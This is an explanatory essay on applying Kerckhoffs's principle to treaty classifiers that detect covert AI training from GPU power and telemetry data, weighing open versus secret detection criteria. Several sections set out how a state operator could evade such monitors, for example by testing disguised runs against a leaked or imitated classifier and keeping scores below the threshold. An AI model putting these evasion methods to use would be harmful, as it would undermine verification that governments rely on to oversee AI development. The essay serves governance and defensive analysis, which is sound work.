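# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret detection criteria for AI treaty workload classifiers

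## What is Kerckhoffs's principle, and what is a treaty workload classifier?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can replace. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published the rule in 1883, and engineers have since extended it to computer security in general and to machine learning. A workload classifier is a detector that uses measurements of running AI chips to determine whether they are training a model or doing something else. Such classifiers could help states check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. In 2026 researchers began to disagree about how far Kerckhoffs's principle should apply to them.

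Suppose two states agree to limit the training of large AI models but permit inference, the use of existing models. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a similar agreement in 2025. One state, the operator, runs a data centre. The verifier, which may be the other state or an inspectorate acting for both, connects a detector to the operator's chips. Before the detector goes live, the operator asks to read its code, and someone has to decide whether to grant the request. An honest operator has good reason to ask, because an alarm could lead to an accusation of breaking the treaty. An operator planning to train a forbidden model has a stronger reason, because it could use the code to rearrange the training run until the detector classified it as inference.

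Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built such a detector and then attacked it. In their last round of attacks, they gave the evader, an operator who disguises model training as permitted work, full knowledge of the detector's internals. They call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. A forum post written in response, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, rejects the comparison. It argues that states that distrust each other will each want to inspect the detector, so the operator will receive the code as a condition of the agreement and won't need to steal it. The post and the paper agree on the measurements, including a 43% detection rate for the hardest disguise under full disclosure. They disagree about how likely the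 operator is to have the code and whether a treaty should plan for it.

### Kerckhoffs's requirements

Kerckhoffs wrote in the years after Prussia's defeat of France in 1870, when armies were coming to depend on the telegraph. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, describes the resulting change as a move from protecting single messages to protecting a whole communication system. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, begins from that difference. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use any number of ingenious tricks. The commanders of an army need a method that will serve them for an unlimited time, and they cannot simply agree on a new one whenever they like. For this harder case he set six requirements:

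1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and it must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. Correspondents must be able to share and remember the key without writing it down, and to change it when they wish.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long set of rules.

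The second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant keeping secret the tables, codebooks and machines that make up the physical part of a system, as distinct from the key. He objected to this because if every commander needs a copy of the codebook, many people hold copies, and any engagement may put one in the enemy's hands. He thought this was reason enough to condemn the enciphering dictionary that the French army was then using. He also noticed that secrecy hampers the defender even when nothing leaks, because an army that must guard its system closely will give it only to a few commanders-in-chief.

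Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the third requirement's clause on replacing the key, and how that clause interacts with the second requirement. If a system must stay secure even when the enemy has the whole apparatus, the key is its only protection. The key can leak too, so its owners need a way to change it.

Some officers of Kerckhoffs's day accepted a weak cipher because they thought they could always switch to a new key. Kerckhoffs replied that the ability to change keys was essential but a deceptive advantage, and that nobody should count on it through the upheavals of a long campaign. Until the key is changed, an enemy who has worked it out can read each new message at once. A secret's value therefore depends on how quickly its owner replaces it in practice, and the owner may do so much more slowly than the design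 allows.

### Shannon's maxim

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations that turn messages into ciphertexts, with one transformation for each key and a probability attached to each. He assumed that the enemy knows the system, including the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key the sender picked. The message stays secret because the sender might have used other keys. A system with a single key has no secrecy, because the codebreaker has the same information as the intended reader.

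Shannon considered the objection that this assumption is too generous to the enemy, who often does not know which system is in use. He replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since the owner of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually. He added that ignorance of the method can count as part of the key. For example, a codebreaker who cannot tell whether a message uses a substitution, transposition or Vigenère cipher can assign a probability to each type and carry on.

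Hiding the type of cipher may give little protection. If the three types are equally likely, this adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to what the codebreaker must find out. By comparison, the key of a simple substitution cipher is one of 26! rearrangements of the alphabet, or about 88 bits. By this measure, keeping a method secret gives some protection, but how much depends on the number of plausible alternatives.

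### Three readings of the principle

People who cite Kerckhoffs may be asking for any of three things, and each implies a different answer to the operator's request to read the code.

On the most modest reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows their method. Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, writes that everything apart from the choice of keys "should be considered public knowledge", which does not itself require designers to publish anything. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the same rule to machine learning. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to test it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, because a defence that survives such an attacker will also survive a less informed one, while the reverse does not follow. A verifier could follow this advice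 by measuring how the detector performs against an operator who knows all of it, and still keep the code secret.

A stronger reading requires the method to actually be public, so the operator can read the code. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army's method to be public, although his second requirement does not strictly demand it. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could share with anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. The forum post similarly proposes making the algorithm and metrics of a treaty detector public.

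The remaining reading is that designers should keep secret only what they can replace. Petitcolas draws it from the second and third requirements together. Any secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few of them and its owners should be able to change them easily. Guillot says that the secret should be whatever is easiest to change after a disclosure. Carlini and colleagues add that a secret must also be impossible to extract by using the system, which matters a great deal for detectors. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh each time it runs meet both conditions. A fixed random value added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

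This last reading would let the operator see most of the detector while the verifier kept some secrets. The forum post combines it with publication by having the verifier keep the measurement schedule and sampling draws secret and replace them for each audit.

### Security through obscurity

The opposite approach is usually called security through obscurity. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as trying to maintain or increase a system's security by keeping the design or construction of a security mechanism secret. Keeping a key secret is not security through obscurity. The glossary extends the objection beyond ciphers to computer and network security. Its test is that reading the source code of a strong access-control protocol should not show anyone how to get around it.

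The definition covers two different practices. In the first, a designer relies on secrecy, so the mechanism fails once an attacker learns how it works. In the second, the designer builds a mechanism that stays secure even when attackers know how it works, then hides it as well to make their work harder. The essay *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity* defends the second practice with the example of a soldier in a sniper area, who already has armour and uses camouflage to lower the risk further. It also cites security services that vary a protected person's route and use several cars to hide which one the person is in.

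These examples are persuasive, but they mix two kinds of secret. The guards choose the route again each day, so it behaves much like a key, and Kerckhoffs would not have objected to keeping it secret. The camouflage is closer to a secret design, because an enemy who learns to see through it can keep using that knowledge. A detector's secrecy is an added layer if the verifier knows how often the detector catches an operator who has read all of it, and can accept that rate. The treaty relies on secrecy if the verifier can accept only the rate for an operator who has read nothing.

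### Training and inference on a chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs data through the model. In the backward pass, it works out how each weight should change to improve the result. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes.

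These differences leave physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times the energy of running inference on it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update makes training stand out the most in a chip's power draw. They expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit this phase, so it would draw less power than the phases around it, which would explain the short dip they see in the power trace. A training run repeats the cycle, which gives the signal a rhythm.

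The proposal to use such traces for regulation predates the detectors. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggested that cloud companies could tell large-scale training from inference using non-confidential data, most of which they already collect. They listed robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems. The treaty setting makes that problem harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China might check each other, and assumed that the cheating party would be a state with ample resources. They judged that classifying chip activity from measures such as power consumption would probably be difficult against such an adversary, though perhaps feasible.

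### How a workload classifier works

A classifier takes sensor readings as input, and the experiments of 2026 used three kinds. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that NVIDIA chips report about themselves once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and clock speed. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single chip, which gives the verifier its own instrument and millions of readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power readings for a whole facility and tracked the rhythm of training in them.

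The steps from sensor reading to classification are much the same in each case, and Kimpson (2026) sets them out most clearly in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the supply current of one chip at about 200,000 readings a second and cut the recording into five-second windows of about a million readings each. From each window he computed 25 features. A feature is a number, computed from the measurements, that the classifier uses to make its decision. Simple features include the mean power or how regularly a signal repeats. Kimpson's features describe the frequencies in the current and the shape of its rise and fall, but ignore its overall strength.

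The classifier turns the features into a score. Kimpson tested a random forest, a method that grows many decision trees from labelled examples and combines their predictions. The classifier has two stages, a design taken from Gargiulo and Kulp. The first forest classifies the window as AI work or not. If it is AI work, a second forest estimates the probability that the work is training, and that probability is the score. Otherwise, the score is zero.

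Last comes the threshold, the score above which the classifier reports training. Writing *s*(*x*) for the score of a window *x* and *τ* for the threshold, the detector flags the window when *s*(*x*) > *τ*. Two rates then describe how well it does:

- The detection rate is the share of training runs, or of windows containing training, that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that the detector wrongly flags.

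A lower threshold catches more training but also wrongly flags more honest work. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training would want a low threshold, while a cloud company would set it higher to avoid troubling its customers. Kimpson scores separate recordings of permitted work and sets the threshold *τ* so that 5% of the scores lie above it. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 864 wrong flags per chip per day. A working monitor therefore needs a further rule, and Kimpson's raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows.

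A detector's measured performance can also depend greatly on whether you count individual observation windows or whole runs. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of the runs that used it.

Verifiers can harden a classifier by retraining it on examples of disguised training. They can also use a signature check, which Kimpson tested alongside the random forest. A signature check learns only from recordings of declared, permitted work and flags whatever departs from them. It needs no examples of training, so the verifier does not have to guess how an evader might behave.

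A "white-box" evader knows the classifier's features, parameters and threshold, and can therefore compute a planned training run's score before the verifier sees the run.

### The parts that could be secret

"The code" in the operator's request covers several separate things, and a treaty could allow the verifier to disclose some and withhold others.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
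| Sensor type | What the verifier measures, and where | On-chip counters, current in a supply cable, power at the facility's meter |
| Feature list | The numbers that the classifier computes from each window | Mean power, regularity of the signal |
| Trained parameters | The values that the classifier acquires from its examples | The branching points in each tree of a random forest |
| Threshold | The score above which the classifier reports training, with any rule for raising an alarm | Three flagged windows out of five |
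| Hardening examples | Recordings of disguised training used to retrain the classifier | The 680 recordings of disguised training made by Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Exempted patterns | Signals that the verifier has agreed to ignore | A permitted job that resembles training, such as a small run below the treaty's limit |
| Measurement schedule | Which chips the verifier measures, and when | A random selection of chips for each audit |
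| Random seeds | The starting values from which a computer generates its random choices | The seed behind the selection of chips, or behind the growth of a random forest |

A signature check has a reference instead of hardening examples. The reference is the set of recordings of permitted work that the check learns from and uses to set its threshold. In Kimpson's design, the verifier makes these recordings on the operator's own chips, so the operator will know what was running at the time even if the verifier keeps the recordings secret.

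Many of these parts are already public for the 2026 detectors. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, Gargiulo and Kulp published their feature list and all their recordings, and Kimpson released his data. A verifier who wanted a secret classifier would have to train a new one on unpublished recordings, and the operators being monitored would still start with a fair idea of how such a detector works.

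## Why do security engineers distrust secret designs, and do their reasons apply here?

Security engineers usually advise publishing a design, even though most of them accept that hiding it makes an attack harder. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, where they set out the profession's case against secrecy. In their account, secrecy keeps away outsiders who would have found the flaws, and owners grow overconfident and put off repairs. Owners also can't replace a leaked design as they would a leaked key. Hall and colleagues admit that much of this case rests on folklore and long experience, with few written records.

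That experience comes mostly from widely used software that its makers can patch. A treaty detector has one main attacker, a state, and very few owners, who may need their rival's permission to change it.

### Outside reviewers and the case of HAWK

Programmers know the argument for outside review as Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so hiding the design mainly affects who finds the flaw first. Companies therefore pay outsiders to report bugs, and researchers publish attacks, usually after giving the owner time to fix the flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses cryptographic standards through open contests and requires entrants to publish their full designs.

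Hall and colleagues use the history of anonymised data to show what review can do. Organisations once posted census records, Netflix viewing histories and student records online after removing the names. Some researchers warned that this was unsafe, with little effect. Practice changed only after others identified people in the published data. If the same holds for treaty detectors, a general warning that operators could disguise training will do less to change practice than demonstrating a disguise that beats a particular detector, which outsiders can't do without access to that detector.

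A recent case shows that open review can work well and has become much easier. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message is authentic. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team entered HAWK in a NIST contest, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

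Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack. The researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, which nobody had deployed, the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

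Open review worked as its defenders say it should, since a well-meaning reviewer found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. But specialists had missed it in two years of public study. Surviving open review is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed before 2026, at least if the reviewers did not use a strong AI model. A university group can now afford a serious search, and a state can afford one easily, so publication now brings capable attackers as quickly as capable reviewers. The $100,000 paid for a search that succeeded, and other searches may find much less. Anthropic reports only small improvements on several other ciphers and hash functions.

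For a treaty detector, the lesson is mostly about when to invite public review. Reviewers could expose a serious flaw in HAWK without much harm because the scheme was still a candidate and NIST had others to choose from. States could likewise publish candidate detectors and invite attacks before they sign. Once a detector is in service, an outsider who publishes a weakness reveals it to the operator and the verifier at the same time, unless the outsider has first reported it privately to the verifier.

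AI has done less to make results easier to check. In the same project, the model took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. A reviewer can likewise test a disguise for a training run by running it and reading the detector's score, but this takes the right chips and sensors, and the reviewer also has to confirm that the disguised run still trains a useful model. Gargiulo and Kulp worked with a single chip, which many outside groups could obtain, but few could test a detector that measures the power use of a whole data centre.

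### Park and Park's model of the search for flaws

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives the first formal explanation of why hiding a system should make it less safe. It models a game between people who search for flaws. Well-meaning searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while malicious searchers exploit it or sell it. Each searcher picks one system to examine, and the first to find a flaw wins that system. Open systems have no examination cost, but closed ones have a cost *k*, which covers the extra work of studying something undocumented and the risk of being sued for it.

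Searchers differ in skill, and a more skilled one is more likely to win. If searcher *i* has skill *s*ᵢ, the chance of being first is

*w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *w*(*s*ⱼ),

where *w* is a weight that rises with skill and the sum runs over everyone examining the same system. Park and Park assume that both kinds of searcher are equally skilled on average. They differ only in their rewards: a malicious searcher tends to gain more from a flaw, because ransoms and black-market sales pay better than professional credit or a company's bounty.

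In the simplest version there are two searchers, one open system and one closed system. The closed system has one attraction, which is that fewer rivals are likely to be looking at it. A searcher with reward *V* chooses it when

*V* × (*p*_closed − *p*_open) > *k*,

where each *p* is the searcher's chance of winning that system. Suppose that moving to the closed system raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points and costs 1 unit. A malicious searcher who values a flaw at 5 expects to gain 2 units and moves. A well-meaning searcher of the same skill who values it at 2 expects to gain 0.8 and stays with the open system. The cost of entry therefore filters the searchers, and those who pay it are disproportionately the ones who profit most from a break.

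The main theorems extend this to a large and uncertain number of searchers, and to many systems of different values. They describe equilibria, in which no searcher could do better by choosing differently while the others carry on as before. With one open and one closed system, Park and Park prove three results:

- If someone finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be well-meaning in the open system than in the closed one.
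- With enough searchers, the overall chance that a well-meaning searcher wins is higher for the open system.
- With enough searchers, the overall chance that a malicious searcher wins is higher for the closed system, provided that very high rewards are more common among malicious searchers than among well-meaning ones.

The number of searchers needed is often small. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits on it for 54 combinations of assumptions, with one searcher in five malicious. The limit was below 100 in 48 of them, and the lowest was 6. The highest, 4,303, came from a case in which the two groups had nearly the same rewards, examining the closed system was expensive, and skill made a large difference.

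### The same game with a state as the attacker

Some of these assumptions hold even more strongly under a treaty. A state that wants a forbidden model has far more to gain from finding a flaw in the detector than any outside researcher does, and the effort of studying a secret detector would hardly deter it. Secrecy therefore deters university researchers and leaves the evading state as the only one looking for flaws.

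The supply of well-meaning searchers is much less certain. In the model, if *m* people examine a system on average, the chance that nobody does is *e*⁻ᵐ. That chance is under 1% with an average of five, but 37% if only one qualified outside group examines a treaty detector on average. Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that a component can be trusted only as far as people have actually scrutinized it, and that volunteers are unlikely to study a dull piece of software as hard as an enemy government would.

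Equal skill is also a poor assumption. Suppose three outside groups and one state examine a published detector. If all four have the same weight in the formula above, the chance that an outsider finds the first flaw is 3 in 4. If the state has ten times the weight of each group, that chance drops to 3 in 13, or 23%. This is still better than the closed case, where no outsider is looking, but it should no longer reassure the verifier much.

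Park and Park also assume that examining an open system is free, at least for some well-meaning searchers. Their limit results may fail if everyone faces even a small cost, although Park and Park expect openness to remain safer in realistic cases. Reading a published classifier takes almost no effort, and the recordings that Kimpson and others have released let anyone test ideas on existing data, but testing a new disguise requires chip time. A treaty body could make the assumption hold by giving outside teams free access to a test facility.

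The most serious mismatch is that the model treats secrecy only as extra work an attacker must do before searching for flaws. Anyone who does that work can find a flaw, and the resulting attack works as well as it would have on an open system. This is often true of software, because someone who has found a bug can usually confirm that the attack works. But an evader who can't see the classifier might do a long study, design a disguise and still not know whether it will pass. If secrecy makes the disguise worse, it protects the verifier in a way that the theorem leaves out.

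The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after a flaw is discovered. It counts a well-meaning discovery as good for security because the owner can then repair the flaw. Software bugs can usually be patched, but a classifier's flaw may not be fixable if its sensors can't distinguish the disguised run from some permitted job.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson reached a more neutral conclusion than Park and Park by looking at total testing time. In large programs, testers find the common bugs quickly and the rare ones slowly, and the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time spent testing. Suppose that hiding the source code makes attackers take five times as long to find any given bug. If the defenders' testers also worked without the source code, they did only a fifth as much effective testing and left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel, so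 an attacker finds a first bug as quickly as before.

The result holds only under four conditions: there are enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, the bugs are independent and follow the same distribution, testers find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson offers the result as a way to find out what matters in a particular case, since any real difference between open and closed systems must come from a condition that fails.

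A treaty classifier breaks all of them. It is a small program, with 25 features in Kimpson's version, so there may be only a few ways past it. They are probably related, because they all involve changing the same physical traces of training. An evader would search deliberately, starting with the easiest disguises. The verifier may take months to replace a detector inside another state's data centre.

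The cancellation also depends on secrecy hampering the defender's testers as much as the attacker. A verifier who keeps the classifier secret can still give its own testers the full code, so that only the operator has to work without it. Anderson considers this possibility for commercial software and finds that it matters little there, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. A treaty detector has no comparable group of outside users, so the benefit of thorough private testing could last. This is one of the better arguments for secrecy in the treaty case.

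Anderson also warns that when a system has many flaws that are each hard to find, fixing some of them may do little to stop an attacker, whether the system is open or closed. If a program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who has spent a million hours will have removed about a thousand bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug was among them is roughly 1 in 1,000. Similarly, if there are very many workable ways to disguise training, outside reviewers could report new ones for years and barely slow the evader down.

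### False confidence and slow repair

In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) distinguish a system's security from its exposure. Security depends on the number and severity of the system's flaws. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on what attackers know. Publishing the source code adds no flaws, so at first security stays the same while exposure rises, but everyone can then judge how exposed the system is. The owner of a closed system may believe its exposure is low while attackers quietly learn more about it.

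Anderson's example is the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. These had been in use for about 20 years without a published attack, but hardly anyone outside the payment industry had examined them, so the lack of attacks did not show that they were secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

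A verifier with a secret detector could make the same mistake. It would see few alarms and could not tell whether the operator was complying or evading the detector. Its published detection rate would also be misleading if it came only from tests on undisguised training. Private tests against a fully informed attacker, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used, would correct this, but other parties would have to trust the verifier's account of the result.

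Whether the verifier would run such tests honestly depends on its incentives. Anderson found that hostile testers uncover far more than evaluators paid by the vendor. He also describes vendors who told customers that published attacks were unimportant, and one that spent the whole grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame. An inspectorate that has certified a detector to its member governments would face similar temptations, because admitting a serious weakness would embarrass it and might encourage an evader. This part of the engineers' case therefore applies almost unchanged. It supports using independent testers with full access and a duty to report to both sides, but it does not obviously support public disclosure.

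The argument that open designs are repaired faster applies less well to treaty detectors. Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence that open-source projects release fixes almost twice as fast as closed ones, so the extra exposure after publication is brief. They limit their argument to general-purpose computers and warn that different considerations may apply to embedded systems, which owners often can't update easily. A detector sealed inside a rival's data centre is much more like an embedded system. If replacing it takes a negotiation and a site visit, the operator could exploit a published flaw until then.

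Secret designs also tend to leak, and their owners can't replace them quickly. Hoepman and Jacobs note that parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows NT became public, which led to a first attack within days. A verifier whose classifier leaked could retrain it, but the new version would still rely on the same physical differences between training and inference. Much of what the operator had learned from the leak would therefore remain useful.

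### When disclosure helps the attacker more

Military planners have long taken the opposite view from cryptographers, and Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to explain how both can be right. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
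|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication makes little difference |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other | Military: keep secret |

Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them all privately, and no authority can make them install a fix, as with users of ordinary software. A treaty has one or two verifiers, who know each other and can order their own staff to update a detector. They gain from disclosure only if outsiders find flaws that their own testers would have missed. In how much disclosure helps defenders, a treaty therefore resembles the military case, unless outside reviewers are numerous and well equipped.

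Swire argues that secrecy works well against a first attack but badly against an attacker who can easily probe the defences many times and learn from each attempt. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms face repeated probing, so their designers put little faith in secrecy. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that analogies between physical and computer security were worthless. This objection is weaker here because the verifier takes physical measurements of a guarded building.

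An operator that has the classifier can test a disguised workload on its own chips many times and check the score after each run. Without the classifier, it can still practice, but it can test the disguise directly only by running the workload under the verifier's sensors, and each attempt risks an accusation. Secrecy therefore keeps the evader's situation closer to Swire's first-time attack, as long as the verifier's reactions don't reveal the score. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. Treaty monitoring is a kind of surveillance, but the watched party has agreed to it and can set conditions on it.

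Hall and colleagues, who otherwise favour transparency, also raise the problem of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Publishing a classifier's features can make it less accurate, because the operator controls the chips and can change the numbers that the features measure, whereas publishing a cipher doesn't weaken its encryption. Hall and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this problem "does not have a good analogue in security research". They still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, since reviewers who can't see them will have a seriously incomplete understanding of the system. This conflict is hard to avoid for a treaty classifier, because the features that reviewers most need to examine are also the ones an evader most wants to know.

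### Hunting an intruder who is already inside

Defenders often complain that they must guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Pavlovic (2011) argues in *Gaming security by obscurity* that the advantage shifts to the defender once the attacker is inside, because the attacker must then hide every marker, or telltale sign, and the defender needs to recognise only one. He compares this to the immune system, which identifies invading organisms by sampling their chemical markers.

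Pavlovic illustrates the idea with a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back wherever the attacker strikes slowly loses ground, but one who gives up a little territory to draw the attacker in, and learns how the attacker behaves, wins in the long run. He concludes that defenders should study their opponents and conceal their own methods, which directly contradicts Kerckhoffs. The result depends on the defender having territory to spare and on the attacker always advancing when lured, and Pavlovic acknowledges that real attackers are more careful.

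Keeping the criteria secret makes workload detection harder to evade. The forbidden training run is already inside a monitored facility, and the evader must make it resemble permitted work in every respect that the verifier measures, because a signature check flags any departure from recordings of permitted work. An evader who has the list of measured features can work through it item by item. Without the list, the evader has to guess which differences matter and hide as many as possible, and hiding each one takes computing time.

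False alarms reduce the advantage, and Pavlovic himself warns that hunting for markers produces many of them. Suppose a verifier treated 25 features as separate alarms, and each independently flagged 5% of permitted windows. About 72% of permitted windows would then set off at least one alarm. To bring that down to 5%, the verifier would have to set each alarm to flag only about 0.2% of permitted windows. The evader would then only have to keep each marker below a much higher threshold, rather than hide it completely.

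## How does a secret classifier differ from a cryptographic key?

A secret classifier lacks most of the properties that make a cryptographic key worth relying on, although a leak does less damage than leaking a key would. It resembles a key in that an evader who can't see the verifier's feature list has to guess what to disguise. A verifier might therefore argue that Kerckhoffs would have allowed the list to stay secret, because he let armies keep their keys secret.

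| Property | 128-bit key | Secret classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possibilities | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 142,506, for 5 features from a known pool of 30 |
| How the owner chooses it | At random | By what separates training from inference |
| Value of a near guess | None | May be enough to evade |
| Cost of replacing it | One new random number | New recordings, training and tests |
| What each use reveals | Nothing useful, if the cipher is sound | A little about where the threshold lies |
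| Why it should be hard to find | Experts have attacked a precisely stated problem for years and failed | No comparable argument |
| Damage if it leaks | Total, until the owner replaces it | Partial: Rahman and Tajdari's detector still caught 43% of the hardest disguise |

### Counting the possibilities

A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to get through all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key. Now suppose that the verifier builds its classifier from 5 features and hides which 5 they are, but the evader knows the pool of 30 they came from. The number of possible sets is

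30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506,

which is worth about 17 bits, since log₂ 142,506 ≈ 17.1. If it takes one minute to train a classifier on a set and score a planned run with it, a hundred machines could work through every set in a day.

Choosing 25 features from a larger pool of 1,000 gives about 165 bits, more than the key has. But many of those features reflect the same physical activity. When a chip works harder, its mean power, peak power and temperature all tend to rise, so a workload that changes one usually changes the others.

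Suppose that all the features, however many there are, track just five physical traits. Any set of features then tests one of only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of those traits, or about 5 bits. The evader doesn't need to find the right combination, because a run that imitates inference closely enough in all five traits will pass whichever features the verifier chose. Such a run takes more computing than one that disguises only the tested traits, and that extra computing is most of what the verifier gains from secrecy.

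The trained parameters look like a much longer secret than a key, since a random forest may have thousands of branching points. But the length of a secret is a poor guide to its strength, even in cryptography. The cipher C2, which protects DVD Audio discs and SD memory cards, has a 56-bit key and a secret substitution table. In *Cryptanalysis of C2*, Borghoff, Knudsen and colleagues count the table as a further 2,048 secret bits. Their attacks take about 2⁴⁸ encryptions if the table is known and about 2⁵³·⁵ if it isn't. The 2,048 extra bits therefore multiply the attackers' work by only about 45, which is what five or six extra bits of a good key would do.

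### Choices that the task dictates

Researchers in steganography, or hiding the fact that a message exists, have had to decide which of their secrets count as keys. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Steganography Security*, exclude what they call procedural elements, such as the size of the blocks into which the software divides an image. The recipient needs the block size to extract the message, but it is still part of the method, so hiding it amounts to hiding the algorithm. A key should be as unpredictable as its length allows, so it should come from a random number generator.

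By this test, a feature list is part of the method. The verifier includes mean power because training affects it, and the evader can reason the same way. The example's figure of 17 bits holds only if all 142,506 sets are equally likely. If there is an even chance that the verifier picked one of 16 obvious sets, an evader who can name those sets will succeed within 16 guesses half the time.

The verifier could choose the features at random instead, but this lowers accuracy. Suppose 6 of the 30 features separate training from inference well. About 30% of random draws would then contain none of the six and produce a poor classifier. The verifier can discard those draws, but the evader will know that every remaining set includes at least one of the six and will disguise those six first.

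### Near guesses

Decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in one of its 128 bits produces gibberish, with no sign that the other 127 bits were right, so an attacker can't improve a guess step by step. Evading a secret classifier is easier, because the evader needs to get one useful training run past the threshold, and approximate knowledge of the classifier may be enough for that.

Let *s*(*x*) be the verifier's score for a run *x*, *τ* the threshold, and *ŝ*(*x*) the score from the evader's own imitation of the classifier. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than *ε* on the disguises the evader is considering. Then any run with *ŝ*(*x*) ≤ *τ* − *ε* also has *s*(*x*) ≤ *τ* and passes. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the error is at most 0.1, a run that scores 0.5 or lower on the imitation will pass. If the evader knows the threshold only roughly, a wider margin can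 cover that uncertainty too.

Accurate classifiers for the same task also tend to resemble each other. If the verifier's classifier and the evader's imitation each get 95% of ordinary windows right, they can disagree on at most 10% of those windows, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. This is a problem for the verifier, because the more accurate its classifier is, the less it can differ from any other accurate classifier. But the bound applies only to ordinary windows, so two classifiers that agree on honest work could still disagree on disguised runs.

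### Replacing the secret and using it

Replacing a key takes a new random number. Ke and colleagues point out that an organisation relying on a secret algorithm may have to update its software, hardware and staff skills to get the same effect. A verifier would need to train a new classifier, measure its false-alarm rate and possibly get the operator's consent to install it. The verifier would also eventually run out of unused features. A pool of 30 features provides only six sets of 5 with no overlap, and the original classifier uses one of them, so the sixth replacement would have to reuse features that earlier leaks may have exposed.

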